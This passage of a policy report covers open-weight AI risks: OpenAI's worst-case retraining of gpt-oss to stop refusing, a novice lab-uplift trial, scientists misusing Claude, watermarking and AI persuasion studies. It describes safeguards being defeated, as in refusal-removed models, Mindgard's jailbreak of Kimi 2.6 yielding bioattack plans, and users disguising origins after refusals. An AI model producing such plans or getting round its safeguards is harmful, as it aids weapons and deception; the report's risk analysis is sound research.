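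The same weakness could help the developer of a hosted model, who could train the model without sensitive biology and let only vetted researchers connect it to a library of sensitive papers. With open weights, users can connect any library.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as good at biology as possible.

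They compared the result with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in biology. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web access.

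OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged that the release would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the competing models in the same way, so they probably overestimated the retrained gpt-oss's lead.

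They also found that a weak filter may achieve very little. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the reduction. A model trained on half as many biology papers may still learn most of the information the papers share.

OpenAI's test was a good way to study one release, but its reassuring result doesn't apply to later models. By the time gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Open-weight models have also improved since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall ability about six months behind the best hosted models, but that comparison covers mathematics, software and general science, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 would count as "High" in biology.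 Somebody would have to repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on GLM-5.2 to find out.

### Novices in a real laboratory

All these tests measure the information a model can provide or the predictions it can make. Making a virus also takes manual skill, the right materials and the ability to notice when an experiment is going wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of how much chatbots help with such work.

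The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They received training only in safety and the basics of using AI. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

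The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial can't rule out a sizable benefit from AI, because so few people finished. When planning it, the researchers expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. If AI doubles the odds of finishing, the AI group would have had nine or ten successes on average instead of about five, and a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference.

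Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

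The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the models had no images of what had gone wrong on their benches.

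Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on hands-on skill as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. The trial results partly support each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task experts had expected to be hard, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

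The trial's largest limitation now is its age. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Today's models are far more capable, and people have had more practice with them. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do alone. Refusals don't explain the result, because the developers had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

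### Scientists who misused Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts but could not say whether the scientists intended any harm. Leong's headline, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026), therefore overstates the evidence.

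In one case from May, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project would have made the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but Anthropic found signs that this project was for a military research body. Leong reports that when Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models by disguising where the requests came from.

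The cases show that people with laboratories and training want this kind of help, but not how much Claude helped, since nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without it. The novice trial didn't test trained scientists. An expert can spot a wrong answer and already knows how to handle cells, so the failures that held the novices back may matter much less for experts.

Anthropic considered older models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 too weak to help a skilled user much with dangerous research, and gave them lighter safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic tightened the rules for newer models because they can handle much more complex science. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says none of its biology cases involved the Fable or Mythos models. This may mean the stricter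 safeguards worked, but those models were available for only part of the period the report covers.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

Anthropic could investigate these scientists because they had to send their requests to its computers. If they had run an open-weight model in their own laboratories, the only safeguards would have been the refusals trained into it.

CAISI tested these refusals on GLM-5.2. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a long, confident, wrong answer could set an attacker back.

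These results describe the model as Z.ai released it, but versions of other models with their refusals removed are easy to find. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common term for removing refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Testing refusals therefore helps estimate what a casual user can get from a model, while OpenAI's worst-case method is better for estimating what a determined user can get.

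The security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi 2.6, without altering the weights. The model then offered plans for a biological attack. This is weak evidence that the model could write a working plan, since CBS News doesn't mention any check by a biologist. Mindgard said it reported the problem to the developer, Moonshot, and received no reply.

### The defender's clock

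Biological attacks also take time to prepare. The novices had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, and almost all failed. But an attacker can spend months preparing in secret, while defenders can start responding only when somebody notices unusual illness. They then have to identify the cause, design a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and deliver it to everyone at risk.

COVID-19 shows how long this takes when nearly everything goes well.

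| Step | What happened | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019 | −11 |
| Identify | Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020 | 0 |
| Design | Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine sequence on January 13 | 2 |
| Test | The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on March 16 | 65 |
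| Test | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech began large trials on July 27 | 198 |
| Authorize | Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2 | 326 |
| Deliver | More than half of the world's people had received a dose by the end of 2021 | 720 |

The table has no separate row for manufacturing because companies and governments paid for factories and doses before the trials finished. If they had waited for the results, delivery would have started months later.

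In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organization that funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorization within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. G7 leaders backed the goal. The COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, so meeting the goal would mean cutting 226 days from that timeline. Designing the vaccine took only two days, so a model that designed it instantly would still leave 324 days of other work.

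Most of the time went into testing. Britain's authorization came 261 days after the first volunteer's dose, more than two and a half times the whole 100-day target. A computer model can't shorten the several weeks volunteers had to wait between their two doses, or the wait afterward for enough people in the comparison group to catch the disease.

Meeting the goal therefore depends mainly on work done before an outbreak. Moderna could move so quickly in January 2020 because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, and knew which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape. If researchers do the same for other families of viruses and test an example vaccine for each, a regulator might accept a smaller trial of the vaccine for a new virus in one of those families. Factories and trial sites also have to be ready before the outbreak.

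Even a partial improvement would be valuable, because while an outbreak is doubling every ten days, getting protection out ten days sooner means the outbreak is half the size when protection arrives. Faster software patches don't usually have this advantage, except against attacks that spread from one machine to another.

### Which steps open models can shorten

Open biology models are most useful for design, which was already the fastest step in developing COVID-19 vaccines. Black and colleagues mention one defensive use, designing the part of a vaccine that trains the immune system. A tool that predicts which mutations will escape antibodies can also help vaccine makers prepare for the next variant, but an attacker could use it to choose mutations. Black and colleagues tested this same ability to see whether Evo 2 had recovered its knowledge of viruses.

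Design takes much longer for some other diseases. Researchers still have no HIV vaccine, partly because the virus changes so quickly, and a model that found a good design could save far more than two days. Antiviral drugs also usually take longer to design than a vaccine like Moderna's, because chemists must find a molecule that blocks the virus without harming the patient. The United States authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 pill, Paxlovid, in December 2021, nearly two years after the virus's genome was published. Even so, a better first design shortens testing only indirectly, by reducing the chance that a trial fails and researchers have to start again.

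Models could help with some of the other steps. A genome model might help a laboratory recognize an unfamiliar virus in a patient's sample, or suggest changes that let a factory produce more of a vaccine protein. But delivery depends on money, refrigerators, staff and public trust. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and a better design tool would have done little to get vaccines to them sooner.

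Open weights matter most to researchers whose requests hosted models refuse. Claude Fable 5 restricts many biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, so a vaccine laboratory could be refused help, as Hugging Face was when it tried to analyze an attack. A laboratory in a country that a provider doesn't serve may have no access at all. Both laboratories could run an open-weight model on their own machines.

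Leaving viral data out of a model's training removes part of this benefit. If the data are public, a vaccine laboratory can retrain the model on them as easily as an attacker can. Exclusion then mainly stops people who lack the skill to retrain a model, and the novice trial suggests that most of them would also struggle in a laboratory. Exclusion is still worthwhile when it hinders legitimate users little, but it is a poor reason to consider a release safe.

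Restricted access also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Project Glasswing gave software defenders a head start of about five months over GLM-5.3's users. The COVID-19 vaccine took more than twice that long to reach authorization, and nobody can start making a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet. Biological defenders with a few months' head start would do better to work on measures that help against many viruses, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and laboratories that can spot an outbreak early.

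## Detecting machine-written text, from GPT-2 to watermarks

Someone can post a false news story minutes after a model writes it, with no laboratory work, and no software patch can protect the people who read it. Defenders have therefore put much of their effort into recognizing machine-written text, so that readers and websites can be suspicious of it. Detecting such text does not show whether it changes anyone's mind.

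### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest.

| 2019 | Parameters | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, and a simple detector |
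| August | 774 million | A standard agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time. It monitored forums for signs of misuse, worked on detectors and gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. One group, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, released in August, and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. But that increase was measured against a version OpenAI had already released, and the increase over the May version was more than four times as large.

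Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI saw people discuss misuse on forums but found no code or actual cases. Those people seemed to have little technical skill, and their interest faded after the initial news coverage. OpenAI acknowledged that states and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

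This doesn't prove that the delay worked. GPT-2 needed a lot of human supervision to reliably write convincing messages, so there might have been little misuse even if OpenAI had released everything in February. The delay also couldn't stop capable teams from building their own versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Later writers treated GPT-2 as a test of staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes its release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure between stages. In 2022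 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Is a generator its own best detector?

OpenAI's final detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy. The researchers built it by training another language model on GPT-2's writing and human writing from the web. The detector was more accurate on longer passages, exceeding 90 percent at about 70 English words. Text from larger models was harder to recognize. The simple detector from May was right 88 percent of the time on the smallest GPT-2 but only 74 percent on the largest.

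In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. People rated propaganda as more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it. But when adapted as a detector, Grover recognized text from Grover models with 92 percent accuracy. The researchers concluded that the best defense against a generator was the generator itself, perhaps because it has already learned which words it tends to choose.

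*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) argues for releasing the text generator Grover. It warns that there will be "little recourse" against attackers if generators stay private, since determined attackers could train their own. Even so, Grover's developers held back the larger versions at first.

Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release could help defenders, but their results weaken part of the case for releasing a model's weights. OpenAI's final detector was based on RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to write text, and it outperformed a detector of similar size based on GPT-2. If that holds generally, defenders need samples of a generator's writing more than they need its weights. A developer could publish samples and keep the model private, as OpenAI did for the two larger versions in May.

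Samples of a model's text also have limits as training data for detectors. Researchers at Facebook found that a detector trained on one model's text worked well on text from similar models but much worse on text from models trained on different data. Defenders who can't run a model themselves depend on its developer to supply samples that resemble what attackers produce.

A teacher or a small website can use a published detector without asking anyone's permission, but someone who wants to deceive them can also use it to see which texts it flags. OpenAI accepted this risk when it released its detector. A company can instead host the detector and limit how often people use it, but honest users then depend on the company for access.

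### The base-rate problem

An accuracy of 95 percent is less useful than it seems. OpenAI tested its detectors on equal amounts of human and machine text, but on a real website the share of machine text may be far smaller. Let b be the share of posts that a machine wrote, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged post is machine-written is

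b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website. A detector that catches 95 percent of machine text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so only 16 percent of its flags would be right.

| Caught | Wrongly flagged | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
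| 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | About 100 | About 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | About 100 | About 1 | 99% |

In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Flags become more reliable as machine text becomes more common. If a machine wrote half the posts, 95 percent of the flags from the first detector in the table would be correct. Honest writers would still face a 5 percent chance of a false accusation each time someone checked their work.

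A detector that misses most machine-written posts can still help a platform find accounts that publish many of them. The Middlebury researchers tried Grover's detector on their extremist versions of GPT-2. It caught only a small share of the text, but it almost never flagged human writing. Suppose a detector catches 2 percent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags one human post in 10,000. An account with 500 machine-written posts would get ten flags on average, while a human account of the same size would probably get none. A platform could reasonably investigate the first account.

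### How a watermark works

A watermark makes detection easier by leaving a statistical pattern in the text as the model writes it. A well-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, works like this:

1. Before the model chooses its next word, a program uses a secret key, usually together with the words just before it, to mark part of the vocabulary. The marked part changes from word to word and looks random to anyone without the key.
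2. The program slightly raises the probability of the marked words, and the model then chooses as usual.
3. To check a text, someone with the key works out which words were marked at each step and counts how many of them appear.

Real systems mark tokens instead of whole words, but work the same way. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes a stricter version that allows only marked words. This makes the pattern stronger but can spoil a sentence when the only sensible next word is unmarked. The softer version lets the model use that word anyway.

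If nobody has watermarked the text, the number of marked words depends on chance and, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The checker can therefore calculate how surprising a count is. If T is the number of words in the text, p the share of the vocabulary that is marked and g the number of marked words found, then

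z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the number of marked words beyond what chance would produce on average. The bottom is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count normally varies. For a text of 200 words, with half the vocabulary marked and 140 marked words found,

z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7.

Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would have a count this high by chance. In a 50-word text with 35 marked words, the share would still be 70 percent, but z would be only 2.8, and about one in 300 unmarked texts would reach that by chance. Watermarks are therefore unreliable on short passages.

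Watermarks have an advantage over ordinary detectors because the checker can choose the rate of false alarms in advance. With an ordinary detector, the checker has to estimate that rate from samples of human writing, and some people's writing may not resemble the samples.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, also leaves a pattern in the choice of words. A model normally uses a random number to choose among likely next words, and SynthID influences that choice. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* reports that Anthropic uses a version of SynthID for Claude.

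### How well watermarks perform

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. In the company's tests, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token passages, at a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent, according to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*. Those figures are for subjects such as psychology, where a model can express an idea in many ways. The detector did much worse on mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. OpenAI also reported that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tested, including SynthID, but outsiders need to check this comparison because OpenAI was testing its own product against a competitor's.

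Watermark detection has the same base-rate problem. If the website's 100 machine-written posts all carried the mark and were 200 tokens long, the detector would find 80 of them and wrongly flag 99 human posts, so 45 percent of its flags would be right. With posts of 400 tokens, that share would rise only to 49 percent, because there would be just as many false alarms. Raising the z threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the marked posts.

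Correctly detecting a watermark also doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. Someone who asks Claude to proofread an essay may get back watermarked text, even though the ideas and most of the wording are their own. Shivam reports in *Anthropic's Claude will invisibly watermark AI-generated text* that Anthropic warns a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. The lack of a mark doesn't prove that a person wrote it, since the text may be short or come from an older model, and editing weakens the mark.

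OpenAI cited these weaknesses as one reason for initially limiting the detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. The restriction also makes it harder for people trying to evade detection to test their texts. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source. As with a cipher, publishing the method needn't expose the watermark as long as the key stays secret.

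### What the rules require

Companies are now adding watermarks largely because of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. The article requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect the mark.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers must mark the output of new systems. Organizations must label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no person has properly reviewed |
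| December 2, 2026 | Providers must also mark the output of systems that were on the market before August 2 |
| February 2, 2027 | Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together |

Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. They exempt computer code and very short outputs.

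The code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. About 190 companies and organizations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories must watermark ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Another law firm, Slaughter and May, says the code makes detectors for unmarked AI content optional on the grounds that they are too immature to meet the law's standards.

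Anthropic is adding its watermark worldwide to Claude models released since August 2 and is working on older ones. OpenAI has limited automatic marking to the EU, but customers elsewhere who build products on its models can turn it on for some models. China, South Korea, India and some American states have also begun to develop or enforce rules on AI-generated material, according to The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*.

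Outsiders can partly check whether a company has kept its promise. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test that needs no key. It gives a model the same choice of words after many different openings and checks whether the model's preferences shift as they would with a watermark. The test works only when the model has a real choice, and some ordinary preferences look just like a watermark.

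The EU has also had to decide who may use the detectors. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who may encounter AI-generated content should be able to check it, ideally with a tool that runs on their own device. Evaders could use such a tool as often as they liked without anyone noticing. The code is stricter about text and, according to the law firm PLMJ, limits less reliable tools, including detectors for text watermarks, to specialists. This protects people from false accusations and makes it harder for evaders to test their text, but an ordinary reader who doubts a post may need a journalist or fact-checker to check it.

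### Why open-weight models can go unmarked

In the example, a program separate from the model's weights adds the watermark while the model is choosing words. The developer of a hosted model can watermark every answer, but whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use that program.

Article 50 reflects this division only in part. A company that builds a chatbot from an open-weight model and offers it in the EU has to mark the output, even if the whole chatbot is open source. A developer that publishes only the weights doesn't have to, though the Commission encourages it to build in a mark. An early draft of the code suggested training a mark into the weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, but Freshfields reports that the final version softened the requirements for model-level marking. A mark in the weights could show up in the output of people who use the model as published,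 but the developer couldn't stop anyone from removing it.

Suppose that 40 of the website's 100 machine-written posts come from an open-weight model without a watermark. A detector that finds 80 percent of marked posts will now catch 48 and miss 52. With about 99 false alarms, about a third of the posts it flags will be machine-written. The unmarked posts may also include the most harmful ones, because people who want to deceive readers have the strongest reason to avoid a watermark.

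To find those posts, the website needs evidence other than their text. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to rely heavily on signs such as how quickly an account produces text, how many accounts share an internet address and how accounts are connected. These signs can expose a coordinated campaign whether a hosted model, an open-weight model or people wrote its posts.

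## Open models trained to persuade

A campaign's effect depends on how many people it reaches and how well its messages persuade them, so it can publish thousands of posts without changing anyone's mind. Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models.

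Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), then chatted in writing with a model that had instructions to argue for one side. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 political issues in all. Afterward the participant rated the statement again. The researchers calculated

persuasive effect = average final rating after a persuasive chat − average final rating in a control group.

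If the two averages are 59 and 50, the effect is nine points, whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a long way.

In the British study, GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of about three points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, but a smaller study could easily miss a three-point difference.

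### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions to see which mattered most.

| Change | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the original training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
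| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open-weight models) | 0.3, possibly zero |
| Tailoring the arguments to the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness most likely comes from OpenAI's further training. That difference was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing. Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared most, had little effect.

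The researchers chose each reply using a reward model, a second model that scores what the first one writes. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to about nine. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger hosted model, had an effect of 8.6 points.

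### Why limits on the largest models would miss some persuaders

Governments sometimes consider rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. By the study's estimates, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o and about 7.5 × 10²³ for Llama-3.1-8B. A rule for models above 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-4o but not Llama-3.1-8B, even if training Llama-3.1-8B had taken 13 times as many operations.

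A University of Oxford announcement, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), quotes Hackenburg as saying that fine-tuning can make tiny models that anyone can download "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Fine-tuning the small model hardly helped. The improvement came from using a reward model to choose among the small model's replies. The reward model was a large hosted model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have cut off access to it.

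A campaign could probably train one of today's stronger open-weight models to do the scoring instead. That would require more powerful hardware and a large set of conversations, with participants' opinions recorded before and after each one. If participants were paid £2 per conversation, 56,283 conversations would cost about £113,000. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a state could. Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media brand, drafted a proposal for an influence project in Africa with an annual budget of up to $600,000, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*.

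A limit on the largest models would still keep some persuasive ability from attackers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8 points, well above the small Llama model's score. But a campaign may not need the most persuasive model, and anyone can tell a model to use facts.

Hosted models also produce political arguments on request. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked four hosted models to argue about immigration or the minimum wage, and the models complied every time. Political argument is a normal use of a chatbot, so a filter that refused it would block students and campaigners along with propagandists. Open weights therefore add little to what a hosted model already offers for a single conversation, but they add more when someone wants to run a large, covert campaign without the provider noticing.

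### Persuasion and accuracy

Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81 percent as accurate, and its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive but lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 percent to 62 percent.

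The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. A large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign would therefore gain little by asking for lies, and it has little reason to remove the ones that appear.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives more evidence that quantity matters. It compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human speed and length, it did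 no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

### Elections and real decisions

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the favored candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the change remained a month later. They say political advertising usually shifts the vote by less than one percentage point. These figures aren't directly comparable,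 because someone's support for a candidate can rise by two points without changing their vote.

Lin and colleagues found larger effects in similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters there moved by ten points or more in many cases. Voters' opinions on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs also shifted by double digits. Many of them had probably thought less about psychedelics than Americans had about Trump.

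Models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although all of them had instructions to be factual.

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 19,145 people and compared them with a campaign video. Chatting with a model raised the share who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The participants spent longer with the models, so the comparison doesn't show that a model persuades more per minute. Prompting the models for facts increased persuasion less consistently than in the British study, and it reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

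*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI could influence behavior such as signing a petition. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the conversations that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that lead to action. In their own test, they gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

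When the same researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect on a fall election, though repeated conversations might have more.

### What a hosted provider can see

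Covert campaigns already use both open-weight and hosted models. CopyCop, a network of fake news websites that researchers link to Russia, at one point published more than 19,000 articles a month, some on sites that imitated the BBC and other established outlets, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. The security company Recorded Future (2025) identified two versions of Llama-3-8B, with their refusals removed, that CopyCop was probably running itself. These models are closely related to the small model in the British experiment, but CopyCop used them to write articles, which are less persuasive than conversations.

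Meta has no control over these copies, so investigators have to look for other evidence of the campaign. They connected CopyCop's websites through shared security certificates and servers in Russia, and through known Russian propaganda outlets that spread its stories. A hosting company can shut down a fake site, but CopyCop keeps copies of its sites at other addresses.

OpenAI can see much more when a campaign uses ChatGPT. In October 2026 it banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation that targeted Latin America. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors, from which investigators learned what the operators claimed to have done. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, as saying that this shortcut "helped get them caught".

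In an earlier case, OpenAI found that one user was writing both comments criticizing a Chinese dissident and Spanish-language articles that appeared in Latin American newspapers. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, said in Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways* that the company couldn't have linked the two without seeing how the user worked with its model.

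But this view is incomplete. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, yet operators there got in through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. An Iranian operation that OpenAI banned in October had been placing articles in real news outlets since July 2025, so monitoring may not stop a campaign quickly. A banned operator can open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model. OpenAI's reports also leave out campaigns that never used its products, and they may overrepresent careless operators.

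### How many people the campaigns reached

The campaigns OpenAI has described usually had small audiences. In August 2026 it banned Russian ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank. Most posts got few views and the institute's official accounts had few followers, though some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers, according to *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (Avcıoğlu, 2026).

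Even without AI, the operators could get plenty of text for almost nothing by copying it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from real academics. To find readers, the operators used ChatGPT to write posts that pointed people to the site.

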